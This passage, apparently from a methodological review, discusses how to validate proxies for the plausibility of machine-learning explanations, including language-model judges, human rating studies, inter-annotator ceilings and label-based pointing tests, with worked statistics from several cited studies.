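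People rated only a small sample of the explanations, so some of these mismatches may be due to chance. But an evaluator without human references would have had only TIGERScore, and would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it in both cases.

### Letting a model write the reference

An evaluator can give a language model the instructions that annotators would have received, ask it to mark the words that justify a label, and score explanations by their overlap with those words. One advantage over gold rationales is that the model can mark reasons for the label the classifier predicted. In the earlier example of "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", the model would mark "masterpiece" as the reason for the mistaken positive label.

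Direct tests of such references are scarce. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave the model Qwen3-14B the related but easier task of listing the facts that an explanation presents as reasons. On 200 explanations, its lists agreed well with those of one person, the paper's author (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Listing stated reasons takes less judgement than choosing them, so the result better supports using models to turn free-text explanations into lists of cited inputs, which an evaluator can then score in other ways, than using them to choose the reasons.

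A model-written reference can also be circular. If the same model or a closely related one produced the explanations, a high overlap may reflect only shared habits. To check for this, the evaluator should have two people mark a small sample of the texts, then compare the model's overlap with each person to the two people's overlap with each other. Even a reference that passes this test measures only what people would mark, which can be a poor guide to what they find convincing, as A2R+P's results with readers showed.

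### A procedure for ratings

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, give a detailed procedure for having a language model rate explanations. They applied it to models that make predictions from tables, such as whether a telephone customer will leave. The steps are:

1. Train the predictive model and generate an explanation, either of one prediction or of the model's general behaviour.
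2. Write down the context: the prediction task, the dataset, the type of model and the explanation method, along with the prediction and some of the input values if the explanation concerns a single case.
3. Choose a stakeholder role and describe it at the start of the prompt. The four roles are machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user.
4. Add the explanation, with neutral definitions of technical terms such as "counterfactual".
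5. Ask for a whole number from 1 to 7 on each of eight qualities, and for a justification of at most 15 words each.
6. Store the ratings with the model, method and role, and compare the averages.

In one prompt, the judge takes the role of an end user without technical training. A model has given a customer a 90.4% probability of staying. The explanation lists three sets of changes that would reverse this prediction. One set adds online backup and paperless billing and raises the customer's total charges from about 221 to 8,285. A reader might reasonably wonder whether such a change is possible for a customer who has just joined.

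The eight qualities are simplicity, clarity, enough information to judge the prediction, help in trusting the model neither too much nor too little, help in deciding what to do, transparency, faithfulness and overall understandability. They don't include plausibility, and an explanation can be simple, clear and easy to understand without convincing anyone. An evaluator who adopts the procedure therefore has to add a question about how convincing the explanation is, which the published validation doesn't cover.

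The judge, GPT-5.4, produced 17,252 sets of ratings. The role it was assigned made a large difference. As an end user, it rated simplicity 1.84 points lower on average than as a developer. The direction of this difference is expected, but it doesn't show that real end users would give the same ratings.

The prompt also names the explanation method being rated. This is risky because language models are trained on a lot of text about these methods. GPT-5.4 rated SHAP's faithfulness 2.23 points higher than LIME's, although it could not examine the predictive models. Its faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a deletion test (rank correlation −0.13), and may partly reflect the methods' reputations. For plausibility, the prompt should contain only what the intended readers will see.

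### What the human validation measured

To validate the judge's ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 adults online, who each rated six explanations of a single customer's case on all eight qualities. The main comparison uses the four text-only explanations, which came from two explanation methods applied to two predictive models. For each explanation and quality, the researchers averaged the 48 people's ratings and, separately, the judge's ratings over its four roles. The Spearman (rank) correlation across the resulting 32 pairs of averages was 0.693, and the judge's averages differed from people's by 0.87 points on average.

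The correlation therefore does not measure agreement on individual ratings. It also combines agreement about which explanation is better with agreement that explanations in general do better on some qualities than on others. These differences between qualities can be large. Across all text-only explanations, the judge's average rating was 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for help in deciding what to do.

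An extreme case shows how much this matters. Suppose that people and the judge agree on the order of the eight qualities, and that the qualities are far enough apart for their ratings never to overlap. Suppose also that the judge ranks the four explanations in exactly the reverse of people's order on every quality. In each quality, the ranks then differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 20, and to 160 over all eight. The Spearman correlation is:

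$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 160}{32 \times (32^2 - 1)} \approx 0.97$$

So a judge that always preferred the worse explanation would score far above 0.693. The real judge was not that bad, but the overall figure doesn't show how well it chose between explanations.

The correlations within each quality cover only four explanations, too few to show this. For simplicity and transparency, the judge's order matched people's perfectly. For clarity, the correlation was 0.39, and for help in deciding what to do it was −0.89, close to a complete reversal. A random order of four explanations matches people's order perfectly one time in 24, so none of these figures is reliable alone. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call them exploratory and recommend the procedure for screening large numbers of explanations before a smaller study with people.

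### Studies with less favourable results

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people, mostly researchers and students, with GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The judges used four measurements to tell two species of iris apart. Each judge saw six flowers with an explanation from LIME, with similar flowers from the training data, and with no explanation. After guessing the species, they rated five statements from 1 to 5, such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." The researchers collected 38 responses from each model to match the number of people.

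Each model's average ratings can be compared with people's in 15 cases (five statements in three conditions). GPT-4o differed significantly from people in nine cases and Mistral in five. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models can tell an explanation from no explanation but are not ready to replace people.

The conclusion is sensible, but these tests are weak evidence for it. Repeated responses from one model vary much less than responses from different people, so even small differences become statistically significant. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of LIME and the similar flowers differed significantly on all five statements, while people's ratings differed significantly on none. A judge that is consistently a point stricter than people can still rank explanation methods correctly, but the study could not test this because it had only two methods. The judges also differed most when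 there was no explanation, and it's unclear what a rating of "this explanation" means in that case.

The quantization study tested agreement between models and people more directly. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues had 48 people rate 15 explanations each for trustworthiness and coherence, with at least two raters per explanation. Half of the 24 sets of explanations contained free-text explanations, and the other half contained edited inputs meant to change the model's answer. Three models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B) rated the same explanations. None of their ratings correlated significantly with people's. The highest correlation was 0.51, for DeepSeek-R1's trustworthiness ratings of free-text explanations.

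That figure is a correlation across 12 averages, and it depends on the one for the compressed 32-billion-parameter model described above. People and DeepSeek-R1 both rated that model's explanations least trustworthy. Without them, the correlation would be about −0.25. The second-highest correlation, 0.50 for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence, would fall to 0.17. Both language models identified the weakest explanations but were of little use for ranking the rest.

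DeepSeek-R1's trustworthiness ratings also could not separate five of the 12 sets, because it gave every explanation in them the maximum of 5, while people's averages ranged from 2.55 to 3.51. On the edited inputs, GPT-OSS-120B rated trustworthiness far lower than people did, with an average of 1.8 compared with their 3.3. The human averages are uncertain as well, since there were only 720 ratings in all, or about 30 per set. These numbers would fit each set having its own two raters, in which case an unusually strict pair could have changed their set's place in the order.

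### True reasons and useless advice

Arunkumar V studied explanations that language models gave for decisions made by fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars it from admission. A model explains that the assets exceed the limit. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be denied again because of the home.

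The rules are exact, so Arunkumar V could compute whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 20 language models on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying explanations whose named facts could reverse the decision if changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.56–0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

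The same judges often did much better when asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67.

Despite the poor result on correctness, the judges' high ratings may be accurate estimates of what people find convincing, since many readers would probably also accept a true reason without asking whether other reasons apply. But the ratings were also almost unrelated to whether the explanation named a rule that had actually led to the denial (0.54–0.56), which suggests that the judges were simply lenient. Deciding between these interpretations would require ratings from people, which the study doesn't have. The study does show that a high rating for correct reasons is not evidence that acting on an explanation will help.

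### How far the results conflict

| Study | Compared with | Basis of the main figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues | 48 people | 32 averages across eight qualities | Rank correlation of 0.69 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 38 people | 15 average ratings per judge | Significant differences on five to nine |
| Wang, Feldhus and colleagues | 48 people | 12 averages for one quality | Highest correlation 0.51, not significant |
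| Arunkumar V | Exact calculation | 2,800 individual explanations per judge | 0.56–0.62 for correct reasons, 0.67–0.97 for the outcome |

The results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With 12 averages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and the quantization study's correlation is 0.51. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.84, which includes both zero correlation and the 0.69 from *XAI-Arena*. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a language model could be a useful judge, but it gives no good reason to rely on one.

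The tasks also differ in difficulty. A judge doesn't need to make fine distinctions to agree that explanations are usually clearer than they are transparent, or to prefer some explanation to none. Quantization often changes a model's explanations only slightly, so the judges had to detect small differences. That task is closer to what most evaluators need, since they usually want to compare similar methods or two versions of the same system.

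The wording of the question matters, since the recourse study changed only the question and kept the explanations and judges the same. The order of questions also had an effect. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of overall quality separated working from failing advice at 0.94 when they followed the question about the outcome, and at 0.89 when Luna answered only the quality question. An evaluator who asks about plausibility at the end of a long list of questions may therefore get an answer shaped by the earlier ones.

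The choice of judge can matter as much. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated 9,988 of their prompts with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. On faithfulness, pairwise correlations between the ratings from these two models and GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.42 to 0.71. On overall understandability, GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings correlated at 0.67, but Claude's and Mistral's were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02).

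### When an argument changes the rating

A judge that reads an explanation may also change its view of the answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, collecting 3,000 plausibility ratings of the answers from people and 13,600 from language models. Some ratings were given after reading a model-written argument for or against the answer. On average, arguments in favour raised the ratings and arguments against lowered them, for both people and models.

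This similarity is mildly encouraging for measuring plausibility, because models would be poor stand-ins for people if arguments changed only people's ratings. But average ratings can shift in the same direction even if people and models respond to different arguments. To test a model judge properly, an evaluator would have to check whether the arguments that change its ratings most also change people's ratings most.

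The experiment also shows why the question must specify what is being judged. "How plausible is this?" could refer to the answer, to the explanation as a justification of the answer, or to the explanation as an account of what the model did. A judge that takes the question to be about the answer may reject even a good explanation of a wrong answer. Researchers should tell the judge that the prediction may be incorrect and ask only whether the explanation is convincing as a reason for it.

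### Favouritism, length and fluency

Evaluators often worry that a judge will favour explanations from its own model family. The recourse study offers limited reassurance. Leaving out each judge's own explanations changed none of the results by more than 0.005, but the explanations came equally from 20 models, so each judge's own were only 5% of what it rated. The measure also depends on how well the ratings separate good advice from bad, so it could stay the same even if a judge added half a point to everything its own model wrote. That half point could decide the result of an evaluation that compares just two models.

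A direct test for favouritism needs judges from at least two model families and human ratings of the same explanations. If a judge overrates its own family's explanations, compared with the human ratings, by more than it overrates those from other families, the difference is an estimate of its favouritism. Without human ratings, the evaluator can compare the judges with each other but can't tell which of them is biased.

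Wang, Feldhus and colleagues suggest that when explanations differ only slightly in quality, judges may fall back on fluency and length. They didn't test this, but an evaluator could easily do so by adding a well-written but uninformative sentence to some of the explanations and checking whether the judge's ratings rise. People may also prefer longer explanations, so a rise counts as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the rise in people's ratings of the same explanations, with and without the added sentence.

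Adding more judges doesn't remove errors they share. In the quantization study, the trustworthiness ratings that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B gave free-text explanations correlated at 0.86, although neither model's ratings correlated significantly with people's. Agreement between judges is useful for finding unstable prompts or unreliable models, but it should not be reported as evidence of validity.

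### A protocol for using a judge

1. Write one question about plausibility and keep other qualities out of the prompt. For the telephone company, it could be: "You are a customer with no technical training. A system predicted that you will stay with the company. The prediction may be wrong. How convincing is the text below as an explanation of why the system made it?" Ask for a whole number from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

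2. Show the judge what readers will see and nothing more. Remove the names of the explanation method, the predictive model and the model that wrote the explanation. If readers will see a heat map, use a judge that accepts images, because a list of scores is a different explanation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues found that adding a plot to the text raised ratings on all eight qualities.

3. Use at least two judges, preferably from families that produced none of the explanations. Record the exact versions and settings, and repeat some of the prompts to see how much the ratings vary by themselves.

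4. Try the prompt on a few dozen explanations. If most ratings are at the top of the scale, have the judge compare pairs of explanations instead, as with human raters. Run each pair in both orders, and count a preference only if it survives the swap.

5. Mix in explanations with a known flaw. Useful ones are an explanation taken from a different input, one that only restates the prediction, and a copy with an empty sentence added. The judge should rate the first two clearly lower than the genuine explanations. If it doesn't, change the prompt or the judge before collecting more ratings.

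6. Have people rate a random sample of the same explanations with the same question, and compare the ratings separately for each quality and, where possible, for each input. The sample should include many different explanations, because 48 raters could not make up for having only four. The participants in *XAI-Arena* received £6.50 each, or £312 in total, so a check of this size is affordable. For the same money, fewer raters and more explanations would have told the researchers more about the judge.

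7. Use the judge only for differences that it can detect in this sample. If it separates good explanations from irrelevant ones but can't order two similar methods as people do, it can screen out failures, and people will have to make the final comparison.

8. Repeat the human check when the judge or the type of explanation changes. In the quantization study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely on free-text explanations but hardly at all on edited inputs, so a judge that works for one type can't be assumed to work for another.

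## Checking a substitute against people

Only a study with people can show whether a substitute measures plausibility, and that applies to tests built from labels as much as to language models. The study can be small. It has seven steps:

1. Decide which human judgement the proxy should predict.
2. Collect that judgement for a sample of explanations.
3. Check that the proxy agrees with people more than chance or a trivial rule would.
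4. Measure agreement on individual explanations and on the averages of explanation methods.
5. Compare the result with the human ceiling.
6. Look separately at cases where the model is wrong or relies on a shortcut.
7. Repeat the check for a new model or domain.

### Choosing the judgement

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation with people. Human-grounded evaluation uses simple tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations. Application-grounded evaluation measures how much an explanation helps with real work, such as whether a programmer fixes code better after reading it. A plausibility proxy should predict the results of a human-grounded study, but doing so is not evidence that it would predict the programmer's performance.

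The evaluator also has to choose between asking people to react to finished explanations and asking them to mark what matters in the input, which produces annotations that can be reused. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, point out that reviewing an explanation may bias people's view of what matters. The two kinds of study can give different results, as they did for A2R+P, which matched gold rationales well but misled readers. They would give similar results if people preferred explanations that match their own reasoning, as Mohseni and Ragan expect. If the claim is that readers find an explanation convincing, the study should collect readers' ratings or their choices between explanations.

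How accurate a proxy must be also depends on its use. To help someone pick one of four explanation methods, it needs to get each method's average right, but to hide poor explanations from users, it must be right about single explanations, which is harder.

### Collecting the sample

Every explanation method should explain the same inputs, so that no method scores better because it was given easier texts. The sample should cover all labels and include enough of the model's errors to analyze separately. If a classifier is 95% accurate, 200 random predictions will contain only about ten errors, so the evaluator should add more. At least three people should rate each explanation, since a single rating can't show whether raters agree.

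The result becomes more precise with more explanations. A measured correlation of 0.5 between proxy and people has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73 with 30 explanations, 0.34 to 0.63 with 100, and 0.39 to 0.60 with 200. Fifty inputs, each explained by four methods, would give 200 explanations, or 600 ratings if three people rate each one. The interval would then be somewhat wider than 0.39 to 0.60 because explanations of the same input aren't independent. Anyone who adjusts the proxy after seeing some of the ratings, for example by rewording a judge's prompt, should test the final version on the remaining ratings.

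Shuffling the proxy's scores among the explanations many times shows how closely they could match people's ratings by chance. Beating a trivial rule, such as counting the highlighted words, is often harder than beating chance. The proxy adds nothing if the word count predicts people's ratings just as well.

### Hybrid documents compared with word lists

Poerner and colleagues tested the same explanation methods on hybrid documents, which is a label-based test, and on newsgroup posts that people had marked, so their results can be used to check the label-based test against human judgment. The marks come from Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark, for which two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted words in posts about electronics and medicine. They looked for words a reader would need to recognize the topic.

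Poerner and colleagues used 188 of these posts, each with one list of relevant words. They dropped the posts that the classifier got wrong, which left 137 to 150 depending on the network. A method gets a hit if its highest-scored word is on the list. The table shows results for the quasi-LSTM, one of the two quasi-recurrent networks, corrected for chance as before.

| Method | Hybrid documents, raw | Hybrid documents, corrected | Word lists, raw | Word lists, corrected |
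|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Omitting seven words at a time | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Decomposition | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Blanking one word at a time | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gradient with sign | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients with sign | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
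| Random word | 0.22 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

Decomposition splits the network's output into a contribution from each word. The two gradient methods multiply the gradient by the word's numerical representation, which keeps the sign.

The two tests rank the eight methods in nearly the same order. When tied methods share the average of their ranks, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 7.5, and the Spearman correlation is:

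$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 7.5}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} \approx 0.91$$

For all twenty methods in the paper, the squared differences add up to 178.5 and the correlation is 0.87. Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, because four of the methods use only the size of the gradient and do badly on both tests. Without them, the correlation is 0.79.

Even at 0.87, a proxy that ranks methods well overall can be badly wrong about the one an evaluator wants to use. Blanking one word at a time ties for ninth of the twenty methods on hybrid documents but comes eighteenth on the word lists, where it is barely better than chance. An evaluator who relied on hybrid documents would have preferred it to the signed gradient, which finds a listed word almost five times as often.

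The absolute scores don't carry over from hybrid documents to the word lists either. DeepLIFT and omitting seven words score the same on hybrid documents but 26 points apart on the word lists. With roughly 140 posts, each word-list score has a sampling error of about four points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Correcting for chance doesn't make the scores carry over. After the correction, LIMSSE's scores on the two tests are almost equal, but those for omitting seven words are 27 points apart.

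The tests also differ in ways other than who supplied the target. Hybrid documents mix sentences from 20 topics, while the word lists cover whole posts on only two. A randomly chosen word is a hit 22% of the time on hybrid documents and 6% of the time on the lists. Any word in the right sentence counts as a hit on hybrid documents, while the other test requires a word on the list. Poerner and colleagues think this difference explains decomposition's drop on the word lists, because quasi-recurrent networks read words in overlapping groups of five, and decomposition may credit a word near the one that mattered. That nearby word is usually in the same sentence but often isn't on the list.

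The same near misses could have lowered the blanking method's score, but they can't be the whole reason for the drop, because the score also fell on the ordinary LSTM, from 0.60 to 0.19, and that model doesn't read words in groups.

The word lists are also an imperfect reference. Some didn't match their posts exactly (one contained "rays" where the post had "x-rays"), so Poerner and colleagues accepted any word that begins or ends a listed word. By this rule, "in" is a hit if "insulin" is on the list. Because each post has only one list, nobody can tell from these data how well a second expert's choices would have scored.

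### Agreement on single explanations

A proxy that ranks methods correctly may still be useless for comparing two explanations from the same method. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues measured how stable SHAP and LIME explanations were when the input changed slightly, and found that stability correlated at up to 0.75 with a language model judge's ratings of faithfulness. They caution that part of this correlation may arise because SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings. To the extent that it does, stability separates SHAP from LIME but doesn't help predict which of two SHAP explanations the judge would rate higher. Their comparison of the judge with people, which combined eight qualities, has a similar weakness.

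The evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation separately within each method. It is also useful to measure how often the explanation people prefer gets the higher proxy score when two methods explain the same input. Chance agreement is 50%, and the evaluator should leave out pairs that people rate equally.

Pointing games need a different analysis because they score each explanation only as a hit or a miss. The evaluator can compare people's average ratings of the hits and the misses. If the averages are 5.1 and 4.9 out of 7, a hit indicates almost nothing about a single explanation, although the hit rate over thousands of texts may still rank methods correctly.

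### Calculating the human ceiling

No proxy can be expected to agree perfectly with people who disagree with one another. Muscato and colleagues report annotator agreement for two hate-speech datasets. In the English dataset, three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that justified their choice. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. In the Portuguese dataset, two experts decided only whether a comment was offensive, and alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the marked words.

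The average overlap between annotators, measured as intersection over union, was 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. (The paper prints the same dataset name for both figures, but their order and the alphas suggest which language each belongs to.) The English average is below the 0.5 that *ERASER* sets as its threshold for a match.

For a single pair of rationales, overlaps of 0.35 and 0.67 correspond to a token F1 of about 0.52 and 0.80. Muscato and colleagues scored their models against the words that a majority of annotators had marked, and a majority vote removes some of the individual quirks that lower agreement between two people. Their best model trained on the English rationales reached a token F1 of 0.68, which seems to beat the human ceiling, but the model and the annotators were compared with different references.

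For ratings, the evaluator can avoid this problem by leaving out one rater at a time:

1. Average the ratings of everyone except one person.
2. Correlate that person's ratings with the average.
3. Correlate the proxy's scores with the same average.
4. Repeat for each person, and average the two sets of correlations.

The proxy is then scored against the same reference as the left-out person. If it does as well as the average person, it can reasonably replace one additional rater.

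A good proxy can do better than that, because it may predict the average opinion without having any one person's quirks. The maximum depends on the number of raters. If the ratings of any two people correlate at *r* and their disagreements are independent, a perfect proxy's correlation with the average of *k* raters would be:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

When two raters correlate at *r* = 0.3, a proxy's correlation with the average rating can be at most 0.75 for three raters, 0.83 for five and 0.95 for twenty. In a study with five raters, one person would correlate with the average of the other four at about 0.44, while a perfect proxy would correlate with that average at 0.79. A proxy at 0.60 would beat a typical rater and still have room to improve. A report should give *r* and the number of raters along with the correlation, because 0.60 would look poor compared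 with 1 and suspiciously good compared with the 0.3 between two people.

### An unsteady reference

The formula treats disagreement as random noise around a shared opinion. If groups of people have different standards, the average may describe none of them. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, looked for such differences among 744 annotators in six groups, defined by age (below 36 or above 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). They used 1,243 texts from two sentiment datasets and one dataset of commonsense questions. For each text, one person from each group chose a label and marked the words that supported it.

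All six people chose the same label for only 522 texts, or 42%. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on these texts, because people who choose different labels will naturally give different reasons. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other groups, while young Black annotators' rationales were the least similar on the sentiment texts.

They then compared the groups' rationales with those of 16 transformer models. On sentiment, the models' rationales usually agreed better with those of older annotators than with those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on one dataset. The groups differed little on the commonsense questions. Models that predicted a group's labels well didn't always match that group's rationales.

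The average token F1 between models and people was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. This gap is nearly a fifth of the score, large enough to reverse a close comparison if one study recruits students and another recruits pensioners. But it probably overstates the true difference, because the highest and lowest of six group averages will differ somewhat by chance even if the groups are alike. The results for the 16 models also aren't independent, because all the models were compared with the same annotations.

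The evaluator should recruit raters who resemble the intended readers and also check whether the proxy agrees with some groups' ratings more than others'. A proxy that matches one group's preferences will look accurate in any study that recruits mainly from that group.

Ratings of finished explanations can vary just as much between people. Muscato and colleagues asked five people of different ages, genders and nationalities to rate explanations for 40 English posts from 1 to 5, and found low agreement. One post mocked girls for joining the Boy Scouts, and the model had highlighted words including "joining", "real" and "women". The plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their average, 2.8, has a standard error of about 0.6, so the average from another five people could easily have been above or below the middle of the scale. Ratings for a more openly abusive post were closer, with four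 4s and one 3.

The choice of score can also change the result when the human data stay the same. Muscato and colleagues compared about ten versions of their models on the English posts. IOU F1 and AUPRC, which both measure agreement with human rationales, were uncorrelated across these versions (0.01), while token F1 and AUPRC correlated at 0.50. These figures are imprecise with so few versions, but they suggest that a proxy validated against one score may not predict the others.

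### Human rationales don't always suffice for the model

When a proxy disagrees with human rationales, the rationales may be at fault, or they may simply differ from what the model needs. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, examined this by testing human rationales in the way researchers usually test those of models. One of their measures is sufficiency. They deleted everything except the marked words and recorded how much the model's probability for its original prediction fell:

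$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid \text{full text}) - p(\hat{y} \mid \text{rationale})\right)$$

Here *ŷ* is the label that the model predicted from the full text. A rationale that preserves the model's confidence scores 1.

Human rationales did not reliably score high with any of the models across six datasets. On five of the six, they scored lower with RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than with simple classifiers such as logistic regression. In one example, the text says that the album *No Way Out* came out on July 1, 1997, and the model has to check a claim about its release year. The annotator's rationale omitted the album's title and had a sufficiency of 0.005.

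In another case, the first sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the second that he is "laying down". The annotator correctly marked exactly those words, and most people would accept the rationale immediately, but its sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the model, which hadn't learned that the two descriptions conflict.

Low sufficiency doesn't always mean the model gets the label wrong. On one of the question-answering datasets, sufficiency was 0.85, yet RoBERTa became more accurate when given only the rationales. On e-SNLI's sentence pairs, sufficiency was 0.77 and accuracy fell significantly. Carton and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa on rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the two rationale-only versions was more accurate than the model given the full text. Human rationales can therefore contain enough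 information to predict the correct label even when they lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

The score also needs a baseline. In a dataset of personal attacks, annotators marked nothing in harmless comments, and the model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. For one such comment, sufficiency was 0.97 although the annotator hadn't marked a single word. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0, in the same way that the correction for chance rescales hit rates:

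$$\text{normalized sufficiency} = \frac{\text{sufficiency of rationale} - \text{sufficiency of empty text}}{1 - \text{sufficiency of empty text}}$$

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites evidence that models answering questions about pictures don't seem to attend to the same regions as people. Where the two differ, a proxy for plausibility should agree with people rather than with the model. To test this, the evaluator can run the model on each human rationale alone and report the proxy's agreement with people separately for rationales that don't preserve the model's prediction. If the proxy agrees with people only where the rationale does preserve the prediction, it is probably measuring something closer to faithfulness.

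Carton and colleagues also found that people often mark more words than a model needs. In film reviews, short review excerpts and personal attacks, they could remove many of the marked words at random with little loss of sufficiency. They conclude that these rationales are redundant because several words give the same evidence. Two annotators could therefore mark different parts of the evidence and both be right, yet overlap very little. A low human ceiling on such texts doesn't necessarily mean that people would reject each other's rationales, and asking them to rate a few would show whether they do.

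### Errors and shortcuts

The comparison between hybrid documents and word lists excluded every post that the classifier got wrong, so any agreement between them may not hold for those posts.

Muscato and colleagues' rating study has a useful design for checking a proxy. Its 40 posts combine correct and incorrect labels with correct and incorrect rationales. The most informative combination is a wrong label with a correct rationale, because the explanation overlaps well with the gold rationale but is a poor reason for the model's prediction. The raters saw the predicted label and said whether they would choose similar words to justify it. If they rate these explanations low but the proxy scores them high, the proxy isn't fit for analyzing errors.

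An evaluator can use shortcuts to test whether a proxy matches people's judgments or the model's behavior. In real data, a classifier may treat the surname "Kolstad" as a sign of electronics. The evaluator can create more shortcuts by adding a made-up word to many training texts that share a label, then checking that the trained classifier relies on it. An explanation that highlights the word is accurate, but readers who don't know the word was added will probably find it unconvincing.

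A proxy for plausibility should give a low score to an explanation that highlights a made-up word. A hybrid document test would count it as a hit whenever the word comes from a text with the predicted label, which is the right result for measuring faithfulness but not plausibility. The evaluator should still have people rate a few of these explanations, because some readers may take an unfamiliar word for a technical term.

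### Repeating the check

Poerner and colleagues' results also show how much validation depends on the model. The rank correlation between hybrid documents and word lists is quite different for their other networks, although the posts, the topics and nearly all the explanation methods are the same.

| Network | Rank correlation between the tests | Blanking one word: hybrid documents | Blanking one word: word lists |
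|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| GRU | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Quasi-LSTM | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Quasi-GRU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| CNN (19 methods) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

If Poerner and colleagues had tested only the GRU, hybrid documents would have seemed a reliable way to judge the blanking method. But the method scores almost the same on hybrid documents with the quasi-LSTM, where it nearly always misses the listed words. On the CNN, all methods scored between 0.70 and 0.90 on hybrid documents, so small differences decide the ranking. Hybrid documents were least reliable in this case, and evaluators usually face such small differences when they compare several good methods.

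Retraining the same model can also matter. Carton and colleagues found that the sufficiency of human rationales sometimes kept changing from one round of training to the next after accuracy had levelled off, so unchanged accuracy is not a good reason to skip the check.

A repeat can be smaller than the original study. The evaluator can have people rate about 50 explanations from the new model, including some of its errors, and see whether agreement is close to the earlier figure. A sample this small will show only a large drop, such as the quasi-LSTM's. A new domain requires new texts, and also new raters if its readers are different people. The evaluator must also recalculate the human ceiling, because people may agree less about the new material.

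## What a high score shows about understanding

An evaluator may take a high plausibility score to show that people find a model's explanations convincing, that people who read them understand the model, or that the model understands its task. Showing that explanations convince people requires readers' ratings, or a proxy that agrees with such ratings. Showing that people understand the model requires testing what they can predict or do after reading the explanations, and showing that the model understands its task requires testing it on new inputs. A score from a test built on existing labels is not enough to support any of these claims, because it depends on the data and the model as well as on the explanation.

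### What has to be true for a hit to count

Tests built from labels give an explanation method a hit when its highest-scored word or sentence lies in a target that the evaluator has derived from the labels. To treat hits as evidence that the method is accurate, the evaluator has to assume that:

- the label locates the relevant evidence,
- the model uses that evidence, and
- the explanation method reports what the model used.

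The score tests all of these assumptions together. A miss suggests that at least one is false but doesn't show which. A hit is also ambiguous, because an inaccurate explanation method may highlight the target even when the model relies on something outside it.

An accurate explanation can count as a hit or a miss depending on the target it is compared with. For example, Poerner and colleagues expect a classifier to treat the surname "Kolstad" as a sign of electronics. If the classifier does rely on the name, highlighting it is accurate whichever target is used. The highlight is a miss against the annotator's word list, which omits the name. In a hybrid document classified as electronics, it is a hit if the name comes from one of its 11 occurrences in electronics posts, but a miss if it comes from one of the other two.

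### How a shortcut penalizes an accurate method

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) distinguishes models that reason as people expect from those that don't, and accurate explanations from inaccurate ones. The table applies both distinctions to a test whose target contains the evidence people expect.

| | Method reports what the model used | Method reports something else |
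|---|---|---|
| Model uses the intended evidence | Hit | Usually a miss |
| Model uses a shortcut outside the target | Miss, although the method is accurate | Hit if the method happens to highlight the target, otherwise a miss |

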